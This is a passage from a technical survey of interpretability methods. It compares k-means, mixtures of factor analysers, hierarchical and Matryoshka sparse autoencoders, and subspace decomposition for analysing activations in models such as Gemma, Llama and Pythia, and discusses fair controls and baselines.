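The long expression estimates the coordinates while allowing for noise. If the noise variance is 1, a single loading of length 3 accounts for nine tenths of the variance in its direction. The offset then includes nine tenths of the displacement in that direction and leaves out the rest as noise, whereas PCA would keep all of it.

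Individual loadings are not unique. If **Q** is a rotation, the loadings **W**ₖ**Q** give exactly the same covariance as **W**ₖ, because **QQ**ᵀ is the identity. For instance, a region with loadings (2, 0) and (0, 1) is identical to one with loadings (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71). Both pairs fit the data equally well, so the data determine only the subspace that the loadings span. A label such as "the television loading" therefore describes an arbitrary choice of axes. An analyst should interpret where an activation lies within the subspace, or adopt a rule for choosing the axes and report it.

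### What the regions of Gemma and Llama contain

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs on activations from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained three per layer, with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, and gave every region ten loadings. They first ran k-means on a sample of 4 million activations to find starting centroids, then trained each MFA on 100 million activations from The Pile, a large collection of mostly English text.

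A language model classified each region by reading 25 contexts to which the region gave a high probability. It called a region narrow if the contexts shared a token or a fixed phrase, and broad if they contained various tokens on one theme. Gemma's regions became mostly narrow as their number grew, while Llama's stayed mostly broad even with 32,000. The team suggests that differences in the models' normalisation and attention may be responsible, but hasn't tested this. A finding about how high-level one model's clusters are may therefore not carry over to another model.

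The labels for regions look reliable, since three people agreed with each other and with the language model on all 29 regions they checked. But a broad region isn't necessarily abstract. A region for the words "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" would count as broad even if any of these words triggered it regardless of context. The 25 contexts also come from the part of the region that the Gaussian fits best, so they may look more uniform than the region's typical members.

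The language model also labelled the two ends of each loading as semantic or syntactic, using the 12 contexts with the highest coordinates and the 12 with the lowest. Semantic loadings were more common in broad regions, and became more common in all regions as the number of regions grew. These labels are less trustworthy, because Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) averaged only 0.29 between people and 0.44 between people and the language model.

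The researchers illustrate the difference between a centroid and its loadings by listing the words whose probability rises when they move an activation towards the centroid or along a loading:

| Region | Centroid | Three of the loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Genres of fiction (Llama, broad) | thriller, horror, sitcom | fantasy and adventure; television; detectives and spies |
| The word "National" (Llama, narrow) | Association, Institute, Museum | historic registers; sports leagues; committees and congresses |
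| The word "developing" (Gemma, narrow) | methodologies, rapidly, scalable | symptoms and diseases; countries; drug development |

The "developing" region closely matches the two-attribute example. The cluster captures the word, and the loadings recover the subject, which k-means would have lost by averaging. But the medical loading applies only to this word. A Gemma region for sleep has its own loading for apnea and insomnia, and MFA does not relate the two loadings. If Gemma has a general feature for medicine, no single part of the MFA represents it.

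A broad concept can also span several regions. The researchers took 670 regions from the MFAs with 8,000 regions, found the three regions with the nearest centroids to each, and asked a language model how many of those three shared the original region's theme. At least one neighbour shared the theme for 61% of the regions, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%, which means that 39% of all the neighbours did. One neighbourhood, for example, covered emotions, with regions for happiness, surprise and other feelings.

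This result needs a comparison with randomly chosen regions, because the judge was told to accept themes that were only related, but it suggests that an MFA splits broad concepts much as a large SAE does. An analyst who wants a single unit for the emotions has to group regions by the distance between their centroids, and so has to choose a similarity measure, a threshold and a grouping rule, as with SAE latents.

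### How much the local directions add

Plain k-means with the same number of centroids had 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error of the MFA, so the ten loadings removed roughly a quarter to a third of the error that centroids alone leave. MFA with 1,000 regions did about as well as k-means with 32,000, and clearly better at layer 18 of Gemma, where its mean squared error was 5.43, compared with 5.97 for k-means. Many of the extra k-means clusters presumably covered variation that a few directions can describe.

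By the same figures, an MFA's loadings still leave about 70% of the error left by its centroids alone. Shafran's group used ten directions for every region to keep training manageable. Ten may be too few for some regions, and the theorem suggests letting the number vary.

The results were mixed when the group compared MFAs with publicly available SAEs. In the group's table, all three MFAs had lower errors than the SAE at layer 8 of Llama, and the largest MFA had a lower error than the SAE at layer 18 of Gemma. The SAEs had lower errors at the other two layers. The table contradicts the group's text, which states that the SAEs had lower errors in every setting.

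Responsibilities always add up to 1, so an MFA assigns every activation to some region, even if the activation is unlike anything in the training data. In that case the label will be misleading, although a large reconstruction error can reveal the problem. An analyst should therefore record the error alongside the label, especially for code or dialogue that was rare in the training text.

### Testing the interpretable share

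The most striking claim for MFA is that people can interpret nearly all of its decomposition. Shafran and colleagues write each reconstruction as a sum of parts **v**ᵢ, decide which parts are interpretable in their context, and calculate

$$\text{interpretable share}=\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{interpretable}}\|\mathbf{v}_i\|_2}{\sum_i\|\mathbf{v}_i\|_2}$$

For MFA the parts are the centroid and the offset, and for an SAE they are the contributions of all the active latents. The average was 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for SAEs, over 50 activations per method. The gap is far too large to be sampling error, but several aspects of the comparison favour MFA.

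An MFA reconstruction has only two parts, so its share can take only four values for a given activation: zero, one, or the fraction belonging to either part. An SAE reconstruction has dozens of parts, many of them small, and each one that seems irrelevant lowers its share. Both methods had a standard deviation of 0.2. For MFA, 48 shares of one and two of zero would give almost exactly the reported mean and standard deviation.

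The procedures for judging the parts also differed. For an SAE latent, a language model decided whether an existing automatic description fitted the token in its context. Such descriptions usually come from a latent's strongest activations, so they may not fit a weak one. For an MFA offset, graduate students looked at the ten activations with the most similar coordinates in the region and the ten with the least similar. The offset passed if the activation shared a clear concept with its neighbours that was absent or much weaker in the distant group. This test didn't require an existing description, and neighbours in activation space very often have something in common.

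MFA also has an advantage because all residual-stream activations share an offset. Its centroids represent absolute positions, so they include this offset, whereas an SAE usually stores it in a bias that the formula omits. Suppose the shared offset has length 10, the centroid differs from it by a perpendicular vector of length 3, and the local offset has length 4. The centroid's length is then 10.4, and if only the centroid is readable, the interpretable share is 72%. Subtracting the shared offset first reduces that share to 43%.

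Finally, the formula doesn't account for what the reconstruction leaves out. A method could score 1 by describing only one obvious property of the activation. The score should therefore appear next to the share of variance explained.

A fairer test would apply the neighbour procedure to both methods. For an SAE, the judges could compare the activations whose codes are most and least similar to the one in question. They could also describe both kinds of unit in advance and then check whether the descriptions fit new activations. The current result is decent evidence that MFA gives shorter descriptions that people find easier to read. Like the coherence test on the Qwen clusters, it doesn't show whether the descriptions are higher-level.

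### A small dictionary for each broad latent

An MFA describes an activation with essentially one region, although the activation may combine many features. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limitation by attaching local decoders to the latents of an SAE. Its hierarchical SAE (H-SAE) builds on earlier evidence that language models represent a category such as "dog" with one direction for whether the category is present and a separate low-dimensional subspace for its possible values, such as breeds. "Corgi" is then the sum of a vector for "dog" and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

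The H-SAE processes an activation in four steps:

1. A top-k encoder selects the k strongest broad latents, or parents. The main experiments use k = 32.
2. For each selected parent, a matrix projects the activation into a small subspace that belongs to that parent, with four or eight dimensions.
3. A small dictionary in this subspace, with 16 or 64 children, keeps only its strongest child.
4. The decoder adds up the contributions of all selected parents and their children:

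$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}\Big(z_j\mathbf{d}_j+\mathbf{\Pi}^{\text{up}}_j\,\mathrm{SAE}_j\big(\mathbf{\Pi}^{\text{down}}_j\mathbf{x}\big)\Big)$$

Here zⱼ and **d**ⱼ are the parent's strength and direction, **Π**ⱼ with the labels "down" and "up" projects into the parent's subspace and back, and SAEⱼ is the parent's small dictionary. The loss also includes a smaller penalty for the error that the parents make without their children. Without it, parents might only switch their dictionaries on and off and have no useful direction of their own.

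The H-SAE has 32 parents active together, so one could represent the word and another could represent the subject, medicine. A property that applies to several parents is still a problem if it appears as a child. For example, a child for "American" under airports has no connection to a child for "American" under newspapers.

The researchers trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. One parent covers marriage and has separate children for weddings, engagements and divorce. It also fires on the Hindi and Serbian words for a wedding. Another parent covers airports. But an explicit hierarchy doesn't guarantee that the parents capture high-level concepts, and some don't. One groups words that sound like "pay", and its child picks out the spelling "Pey".

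The H-SAE reconstructed activations better than ordinary top-k SAEs with as many latents as it had parents. But it can use up to 64 active entries instead of 32, because each active parent can add a child, and it has many more directions to choose from. The additional computation is small because only the dictionaries of active parents run.

Absorption on the first-letter task was also lower, and it grew more slowly with dictionary size. This gain is more relevant to higher-level features, because a parent feature can stay active while its child feature represents the exception.

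Muchane's group also tested whether features stay the same across languages. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, and compared the eight strongest latents at the last token. Their score counts the latents that the two lists don't share, which is easy to convert into the number they do share:

| Languages | Shared latents out of 8, H-SAE | Shared latents out of 8, ordinary SAE |
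|---|---|---|
| English and French | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| English and Spanish | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| English and German | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| French and Spanish | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| French and German | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Spanish and German | 4.3 | 3.4 |

The H-SAE shares between 0.7 and 0.9 more latents in every pair. This is direct but modest evidence of greater abstraction, and there is no equivalent among the MFA results. The evidence would be stronger with a control for breadth, since an ordinary SAE with fewer, broader latents might share as many. The test also uses only the last token of each passage, which will often be a punctuation mark or, after translation, a different word.

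None of these tests shows that the children are more specific than their parents in the intended way. When Grandien's group tested an H-SAE on image encoders, most children were not more specific in this way. The examples from Gemma look better, but the researchers selected them for illustration.

Giving each group its own dictionary isn't enough to make the groups meaningful. Muchane and colleagues cite Switch SAEs, which save computation by sending each activation to one of several smaller SAEs. The decoder directions within these smaller SAEs did not form any particular clusters. If the H-SAE does better, this is probably because each of its dictionaries depends on a latent that must also help reconstruct the activation.

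The way a method measures distance also matters. In a small trial, Muchane's group applied the H-SAE to the vectors that Gemma uses to score each token in its vocabulary. The features made sense only after the researchers rescaled these vectors so that they varied equally in all directions. The researchers judged the results by eye and did not use activations, but the trial is a reason to repeat any clustering with rescaled activations and see whether the same groups appear.

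### Dividing dimensions instead of points

K-means and MFA divide activations into groups. An alternative is to divide the dimensions of activation space into subspaces and describe every activation by its position in each one. In the two-attribute example, an ideal division has one subspace for the word and another for the subject. Each subspace then contains 100 distinct points, so representing the combinations doesn't require 10,000 clusters.

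*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) finds such subspaces without labels. It starts from the idea that mutually exclusive features, such as the current word being "cat" or being "dog", can share a subspace because only one is present at a time. Features that vary independently should lie in perpendicular subspaces so that they don't interfere.

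A correct division brings activations close together within each subspace. In a sample of 1,000 activations from the two-attribute example, almost every word and every subject occurs more than once, so almost every activation has an exact match in the word subspace and another in the subject subspace. But only about one activation in ten shares both its word and its subject with another activation, so neighbours are farther apart in a subspace that mixes the two attributes.

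The method, called neighbour distance minimization, uses this as its training objective:

1. Rotate activation space with a trainable matrix, and cut the rotated coordinates into small blocks of equal size.
2. Within each block, find every activation's nearest neighbour.
3. Adjust the rotation to reduce the average distance to these neighbours.
4. At intervals, estimate how much information each pair of blocks shares, and merge pairs above a threshold. Stop when no pair exceeds it.

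One test used artificial data with 40 features in two exclusive groups, compressed into 12 dimensions. This method recovered the two groups almost perfectly as two six-dimensional subspaces.

Huang and Hahn's results for GPT-2 small clearly show the separation that k-means lacks. For one occurrence of the word "a" at layer 4, they looked up the most similar activations in each subspace. In one subspace, the matches all had the same current word. In another they had the same previous word, "under", in a third they had similar positions in the text, and in a fourth they shared a topic, licences and permission. The subspaces had largely the same roles for other words, so topic appears as a variable separate from the current word.

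The researchers tested the subspaces against computations that earlier work had traced in GPT-2, using interchange interventions on five variables, such as the previous token and the name of a sentence's subject. If a subspace corresponds to the variable, replacing that subspace alone should cause most of the effect. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and approaches 1 when a single subspace causes the entire effect. They considered values above 0.6 satisfactory. The average was 0.71 for their method, 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of SAE latents, and 0.21 for random subspaces.

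The new method's advantage over clustered latents depends on how one measures the effects. The averages of 0.71 and 0.56 combine raw effects with effects divided by each subspace's dimension and by its variance. For raw effects alone, the average over the five tests is 0.69 for the new method and 0.68 for clustered latents, which did better on two of the five. Most of the gap comes from dividing by dimension. That correction is reasonable, because a large subspace can have a large effect just by containing more of the activation. However, Huang and Hahn chose their settings using the same five tests.

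The researchers found further evidence in larger models by using prompts with a false statement, such as one that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. When asked to complete the sentence again, Qwen2.5-1.5B repeated the false answer about 60% of the time and otherwise correctly answered "Physics". The researchers then replaced a 256-dimensional subspace with its values from prompts about an invented person. The model then gave the false answer every time, as if the stored fact were no longer available. Replacing the same subspace with values from prompts that disrupted only the earlier statement did not have this effect. A separate 64-dimensional subspace mattered for using the statement in the prompt. The exact roles of the two subspaces remain uncertain because no one has traced the full computation in this model.

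The method requires the subspaces to be perpendicular, but real features may not be. Its blocks start with at least 32 dimensions, so a simple variable such as sentiment may share a subspace with others. Some of the smaller subspaces had no clear interpretation, and the content of a subspace could change when a particular mechanism became active.

A subspace identifies a variable, such as the topic, and a cluster within it could identify one of that variable's values, such as medicine. An analyst could therefore run k-means or fit an MFA inside the topic subspace alone, where differences between words would no longer dominate the distances between activations. If the clusters still split by word, the subspace hasn't isolated the topic, and the analyst would learn this before interpreting any clusters.

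## Comparing clusters and sparse codes on equal terms

In most of the comparisons so far, the clusters and the SAE latents differed in more than the method that produced them. The clusters were broader, or came from longer stretches of text, or had labels from another source, and any of these differences could explain an advantage. Before crediting the clustering, an analyst should match five things, or at least report them:

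- the number of vectors that each method stores
- the amount of information that each method records about one activation
- the training data, including the token positions and the preprocessing
- the sampling of the examples that a judge reads
- the procedure for writing labels

### Data, examples and labels

The simplest way to match the data is to train both methods on the same stored activations. Most published comparisons instead compare new clusters with an SAE that someone else trained on another corpus. Even with the same number of activations, the amount of training can differ, because k-means usually makes many passes over its sample, while SAE training often makes only one.

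The choice of examples can favour one method even when a judge sees the same number from each, as in the decoy test on the Qwen clusters. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* uses a better procedure, labelling each of its categories from 100 of the strongest examples and 100 random ones. The random examples show what a typical member looks like, and the same mixture would work for clusters.

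Labels need the most care, because the instructions for writing them can make a feature sound abstract. For the reasoning categories, the researchers asked a language model to name the cognitive function that the sentences serve, and to keep the title simple and abstract. A person then labelled 15 of the categories from the examples alone. Eight of these labels matched the language model's, six matched partly and one did not. Where they differed, the person tended to name the subject matter. For one category, the language model's "Applying Known Formulas" sounds more high-level than the person's "Calculate physical properties", though both labels may be accurate.

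Clusters labelled with such a prompt would therefore sound more abstract than latents with existing descriptions, even if both contained the same text. The comparison by Shafran and colleagues has a milder version of this problem, because only their MFA regions received new labels. A fairer comparison would use one labelling model, with the same prompt and number of examples for both methods, and then test the labels on new text.

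### Working out the budget

Take an MFA with 8,000 regions and ten loadings per region. Each region stores a centroid and its loadings, and naming one region out of 8,000 takes about 13 bits:

$$8{,}000\times(1+10)=88{,}000\ \text{vectors},\qquad \log_2 8{,}000\approx 13.0\ \text{bits}$$

Now take an SAE with 16,384 latents, 50 of them active on each activation. It stores 16,384 decoder vectors, and the number of bits needed to name the active latents is

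$$\log_2\binom{16{,}384}{50}\approx 50\times 14-\log_2(50!)\approx 700-214=486\ \text{bits}$$

Naming one latent takes 14 bits because 16,384 is 2¹⁴. The subtraction is there because the order of the 50 latents doesn't matter.

| | MFA | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Stored vectors | 88,000 | 16,384 |
| Bits to name the active parts | 13 | 486 |
| Coordinates or strengths | 10 | 50 |

The MFA stores over five times as many vectors as the SAE, but it records much less about each activation. (This count leaves out the SAE's encoder vectors, one per latent, which would double its total to 32,768. An MFA needs no separate encoder because it computes its coordinates from the loadings and noise variances.) If each coordinate or strength takes 8 bits, the MFA uses 13 + 80 = 93 bits per activation and the SAE uses 486 + 400 = 886.

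An analyst can't match the two methods on every measure at once. An SAE of this size that used only 93 bits per activation would have four or five active latents. An MFA with 321 regions and 50 loadings each would have 16,371 vectors, almost exactly as many as the SAE's decoder, and would also record 50 coordinates per activation. But identifying its region would take only about 8 bits, while identifying the SAE's active latents takes 486. Changing the settings can't close that gap, because an SAE chooses a new combination of directions for each activation, whereas an MFA region always uses the same ones. A sensible comparison therefore varies the sizes of both methods and plots the results against storage and against bits.

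The bit counts are also upper limits, reached only if all regions, or all combinations of latents, are equally common. In practice, some are more common than others, as in the codebook of Garg's group.

The main comparison by Shafran and colleagues was reasonably fair in terms of storage. It compared MFAs with 8,000 regions to SAEs with about 65,000 latents for Gemma and 131,000 for Llama. At layer 18 of Gemma, the mean squared errors were nearly equal, at 4.68 for the MFA and 4.60 for the SAE. At layer 6, the MFA's error was about 50% higher. The MFA's much lower error at layer 8 of Llama looks less trustworthy, because k-means with only 1,000 centroids also had less than a third of the SAE's error there. One centroid out of 1,000 can hardly describe an activation better than a dictionary of 131,000 latents unless something went wrong. The SAE may have received activations on a scale it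 wasn't trained for, or it may have reconstructed a few activations with very large norms badly.

### How much variance one cluster explains

Plain k-means has no loadings, so it shows how well a single cluster can reconstruct an activation. Heimersheim tested it on activations from layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a small open model with a 512-dimensional residual stream, using web text cut into blocks of 128 tokens. Heimersheim fitted 4,096 or 16,384 clusters to samples of 100,000 or a million activations, measured the reconstruction on a separate 100,000, and compared the results with those of public SAEs that had the same numbers of latents.

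With one active cluster per activation, k-means explained 72% to 87% of the variance. Ordinary SAEs explained a comparable share, but the better SAEs often exceeded 90%. Heimersheim said the result was not evidence for or against SAEs.

The figure Heimersheim first published was higher. Clusters seemed to explain up to 90%, which only SAEs with more than 100 active latents could match. Heimersheim withdrew this after other researchers questioned the calculation. The main error was that the scores for the clusters and the SAEs used different definitions of unexplained variance:

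$$\text{ratio of averages}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2},\qquad \text{average of ratios}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}\right]$$

Here **x̄** is the mean activation. The conventional definition is the ratio of averages, and the corrected comparison uses it throughout.

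The two definitions can give very different results when a few activations lie far from the mean. Suppose 99 activations have a squared distance of 1 from the mean and a squared error of 0.4, and one has a squared distance of 901 and a squared error of 9. The ratio of averages is 48.6/1,000, so the reconstruction explains 95% of the variance. The average of ratios is about 0.40, so by that definition it explains only 60%. A centroid that describes only the outlier can therefore raise the conventional score a lot. Heimersheim's code keeps every token position, including the first, where many models have unusually long activations. The test is worth repeating without that position.

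Another researcher ran a similar check on GPT-2. K-means with 3,072 centroids explained about 87% of the variance, while an SAE with 32 active latents explained about 95%. The researcher had earlier found that a top-k SAE with only four active latents did about as well as k-means.

Heimersheim also tested two variations. Letting each cluster have a variable strength, as a latent does, gave slightly better results than plain k-means. Combining global PCA directions with a single cluster did roughly as well as ordinary SAEs with the same total number of vectors. PCA directions are active on every input, so a good reconstruction evidently requires neither a code made of many sparse features nor meaningful clusters.

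Heimersheim also tried k-means on random data and got 70% to 85%, but warned that the code was unchecked and the result shouldn't be trusted. The result can't be right for round Gaussian noise. For such noise in d dimensions, information theory limits what K centroids can explain on new data:

$$\text{variance explained}\le 1-K^{-2/d}$$

With 16,384 centroids and 512 dimensions, the limit is about 4%. It reaches 80% only when the number of dimensions falls to about 12. So unless the code had an error, the random data must have had most of its variance in a few directions, as real activations often do.

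A useful baseline is Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the activations, because it has no separate groups. If k-means explains 80% of the variance in the real activations and 75% in the Gaussian copy, most of its score comes from a few dominant directions and at most a small part comes from groups.

### Readable features in a network that has learned nothing

The Gaussian copy is a baseline for reconstruction. Readability requires a different baseline, because patterns in the text itself can persist in a network with random weights.

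*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applied this check to SAEs. The researchers trained top-k SAEs with 32 active latents on several versions of the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random values of the same average size and spread
- the same, but with the learned word embeddings left in place
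- the model as it was before training began
- a control in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation

A language model wrote a description of each latent. It was then given passages with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether those were the tokens that activate the latent. Scores for the trained and randomised versions of the largest model overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between the two versions was clearer for the smallest model.

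Latents can be readable even when the network has learned nothing. A random network still gives a word a similar vector each time it occurs. If an activation is a sparse combination of directions, **x** = **Dz**, then multiplying it by a random matrix **W** gives **Wx** = (**WD**)**z**, which has new directions but the same sparse code **z**. An SAE can then recover latents for particular words, and these are easy to describe.

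The entropy of a latent's activation over the vocabulary, introduced earlier as a rough screen for abstraction, did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. It rose with depth in the trained models but not in the randomised ones, whose latents mostly responded to one word or a few. SAEs may still find learned features in trained models; the researchers conclude only that average readability doesn't show that they do. They tested only the Pythia models, and Bricken's group had found that readability scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

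Clusters are probably at least as vulnerable. A large random matrix roughly preserves the distances between points, and k-means depends only on distances. The many single-word clusters in Qwen could therefore have counterparts in a random network.

Running the same clustering on each version would also show where a cluster comes from. If a cluster of place names appears only with the learned embeddings, the grouping comes from the embeddings rather than the layers above. If a cluster for grief appears in the trained model but in none of the random ones, it depends on what the layers learned, though this doesn't show that the model uses it.

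One can also randomise the autoencoder but not the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with a frozen random encoder or decoder did only 3% to 8% worse than fully trained ones on sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can detect a known property from five latents. The equivalent for clusters is to pick random activations as centroids and keep them fixed. If these score as well as fitted centroids, the fitting contributed little.

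### An equally coarse sparse code

The most important control is an SAE that is as coarse as the clusters. When there are only 64 clusters for all text, each will be broad. Comparing them with latents from a dictionary of 65,536 mixes the effect of clustering with the effect of having few units.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* tests small dictionaries on about 430,000 sentences that reasoning models wrote while answering exam questions. The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence and trained top-k SAEs with 5 to 50 latents, three active at a time. Language models scored the resulting categories by how reliably sentences could be sorted into them, how well each sentence fitted its category, and how distinct the categories were. Across nine models, the combined score rose with dictionary size but levelled off at around 10 to 20 categories.

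The categories included applying a known formula and stating an intermediate result. They describe what a sentence does in an argument, so the same category can apply to sentences about physics and economics. An SAE produced these categories, even though they are the kind of features that clusters are supposed to provide.

For each category, the researchers also trained a vector that pushes a base model, the version before reasoning training, towards that kind of step. Wherever the base model and the reasoning model predicted different next tokens, they used the SAE to select which vector to apply. This closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base model and the reasoning model for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only about a tenth of it for models trained to imitate another model's reasoning.

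When the researchers chose the category at random in two of the reinforcement-learning models, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, so the choice of category carried useful information. But the vectors were trained separately, so the experiment provides little evidence about the SAE's own directions.

Part of the abstraction probably comes from averaging over sentences, just as averaging over chunks made latents more abstract in the work of Wang's group. A comparison with clusters should therefore run k-means on the same sentence averages. For an SAE with 15 latents, three of them active at a time, it should run k-means with 15 clusters to match the number of latents, and again with 455 to match the number of possible combinations of active latents.

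For token-level clusters, an analyst can match the average breadth instead. An SAE with 1,600 latents and an L0 of 25 has the same average breadth as 64 clusters, because each latent fires on an average of 25/1,600, or 1/64, of tokens. Breadth varies a lot around the average, so pairing each cluster with latents that fire about as often as the cluster occurs is safer still.

### Broad latents in a Matryoshka SAE

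A small dictionary is an imperfect control because it may blend correlated features. If the clusters beat it, that could be because blending made its latents worse. A Matryoshka SAE is a stronger baseline because it has room for narrow features and still keeps the broad ones.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several nested dictionaries within one SAE. The smallest consists of the first few latents, the next adds more, and the largest contains them all. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of every size m in the chosen list:

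$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{dec}-\sum_{i=1}^{m}f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|_2^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

The last part is a standard auxiliary term. To enforce sparsity, the autoencoder keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token around a fixed average.

The earlier example of "short" and "starts with S", with two perpendicular directions of length 1, shows why broad latents survive. In an ordinary SAE, absorption doesn't reduce accuracy in this example. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the broad latent but not the narrow one. If the broad latent fires on "short", the smallest dictionary misses only the narrow direction, with a squared error of 1. If the broad latent doesn't fire, the dictionary misses both directions, with a squared error of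 2. Absorption therefore increases the smallest dictionary's error, and later latents can't reduce that error because they aren't in that dictionary.

Bussmann and colleagues confirmed this with artificial features arranged in a tree, where the parent latents of a Matryoshka SAE stayed active when a child feature was present. In a small model trained on children's stories, absorption appeared as ordinary SAEs grew. For example, a latent for female words and names fired on "Lily" in a dictionary of 300 latents, but its counterpart in a dictionary of 1,000 did not.

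Broad clusters are best compared with the early latents of a Matryoshka SAE, which tend to be broad. A random sample of the whole dictionary would consist mostly of late, narrow latents. The comparison with the Qwen clusters used a Matryoshka SAE, but an average over its latents doesn't show how the earliest ones performed.

The early latents may still blend features for the same reason, since the smallest nested dictionary is itself small. An analyst should therefore include both kinds of control.

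With these controls, the effect of coarseness can be separated from the effect of clustering. Suppose the measure is the share of activation that survives a paraphrase, and four runs on the same activations give these invented results:

| | SAE | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Many narrow units | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Few broad units | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Clusters have a real advantage only if they beat SAE latents of the same breadth, trained on the same activations. The broad clusters score 0.30 higher than the narrow latents, but making the SAE coarser produces 0.25 of that gain, so clustering adds only 0.05. If the broad latents had matched the clusters' score of 0.60, the whole gain would have come from coarseness.

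### Whether the same features come back

A feature that disappears when training is repeated with a different random seed is a poor candidate for something the model represents. Large SAEs have many such features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* cites a study in which only about 30% of latents had a match in a second run on the same data.

Its own small SAE did much better. The researchers trained a 15-latent dictionary with five seeds. For every two runs, they paired the latents one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. A pair counted as matched if the cosine between its directions exceeded 0.7. On average 93.3% of the pairs matched, and the mean cosine was 0.886.

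The threshold may be too lenient, though. The researchers also report that the decoder directions within their SAEs had cosines near 1 with one another. If that was true of this SAE, almost any pair would have passed. But three of the 15 pairs failed in one comparison, so it may not have been true here. The average cosine of randomly paired latents would show whether the threshold is too lenient, as would comparing the sentences that activate them.

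Size affects stability, so if 64 clusters recur more reliably than 65,536 latents, this may be because there are fewer of them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee stability, since the most useful latents can differ between training runs and between sparsity levels. The coarse controls therefore need several seeds as well.

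One measure that applies to both clusters and latents is the overlap between the sets of tokens that two units cover. The Jaccard index from the section on grouping latents measures this overlap, but broad units score higher on it by chance. Two unrelated units that each cover a share p of tokens have an expected index of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.33 when each covers half the tokens and 0.005 when each covers 1%. An analyst should subtract this chance level or compare only units of similar breadth.

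High stability is necessary but fairly easy to achieve. A cluster for the word "in" would probably appear in every run, and it might appear in a random network too.

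## Checking that the members of a cluster have the same effect

A readable, stable cluster can still combine latents that have opposite effects on the model's output. Suppose latents A, B and C all fire on passages about interest rates, and a grouping method puts them together. An analyst removes each one alone from the same passage and records the change in the logit for "rise", which is the model's score for that token before scores are converted into probabilities. The logit changes by +2.0 without A, +1.6 without B and −1.8 without C. A and B were therefore lowering the logit and C was raising it, a difference that the shared label "interest rates" doesn't show.

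Removing the whole group would also hide that one member has the opposite effect from the others. If the effects simply add up, the total is +1.8, about the effect of A or B alone, so the analyst would conclude that the group mildly discourages "rise".

### The test of equal effects

To detect such cases, the analyst has to change the members one at a time:

1. For each latent i, collect contexts in which it is active.
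2. In each context c, run the model with the SAE's full reconstruction in place of the activation, then again with latent i set to zero. The effect of removing the latent is the difference between the two sets of logits:

$$\Delta_i^{(c)}=\boldsymbol{\ell}\big(\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(c)}-f_i^{(c)}\mathbf{d}_i\big)-\boldsymbol{\ell}\big(\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(c)}\big)$$

3. Subtract the average change over the vocabulary, because raising every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes unrelated effects look alike. Then divide each effect by its length.
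4. Average the cosine between effects for pairs in the same cluster, for pairs in different clusters, and for pairs in shuffled clusters of the same sizes.

Using the original activation as the baseline in step 2 would add the SAE's reconstruction error to every measured effect. All latents in a context would share that error, so their effects would look more similar than they are.

For n effects of length 1 with sum **S**, there is a quick formula for the average cosine over all pairs:

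$$\text{average cosine}=\frac{\|\mathbf{S}\|^2-n}{n(n-1)}$$

If we look only at the logit for "rise", the effects of A, B and C become +1, +1 and −1. Their sum is 1, so the average cosine between pairs is (1 − 3)/6, or −0.33. Cosines ignore size, so the analyst should also report the lengths of the effects.

These invented results show how to read the test:

| Pairs of effects | Average cosine |
|---|---|
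| Same latent, different contexts | 0.35 |
| Different latents, same cluster | 0.30 |
| Different latents, different clusters | 0.05 |
| Different latents, same shuffled cluster | 0.06 |

Here the members of a cluster resemble one another almost as much as a latent resembles itself, which is about the maximum possible for a cluster. If the second value were 0.10, the clusters would still score higher than the shuffled ones, but their members would have effects with little in common.

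Clusters built from decoder directions can easily beat shuffled clusters. Two latents with similar directions change the activation in nearly the same way, so they should have similar effects whether or not they belong to one concept. A stricter control uses pairs of latents that have equally similar directions but come from different clusters. For clusters based on co-activation, the shuffling should swap only latents that fire on the same kind of text.

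The members of a k-means cluster are activations, so the analyst needs a different intervention. One option is to subtract the same vector (the centroid minus the overall mean) from every member and compare the resulting logit changes. Because the vector is the same each time, any differences between those changes come from the contexts.

### How much one latent's effect varies

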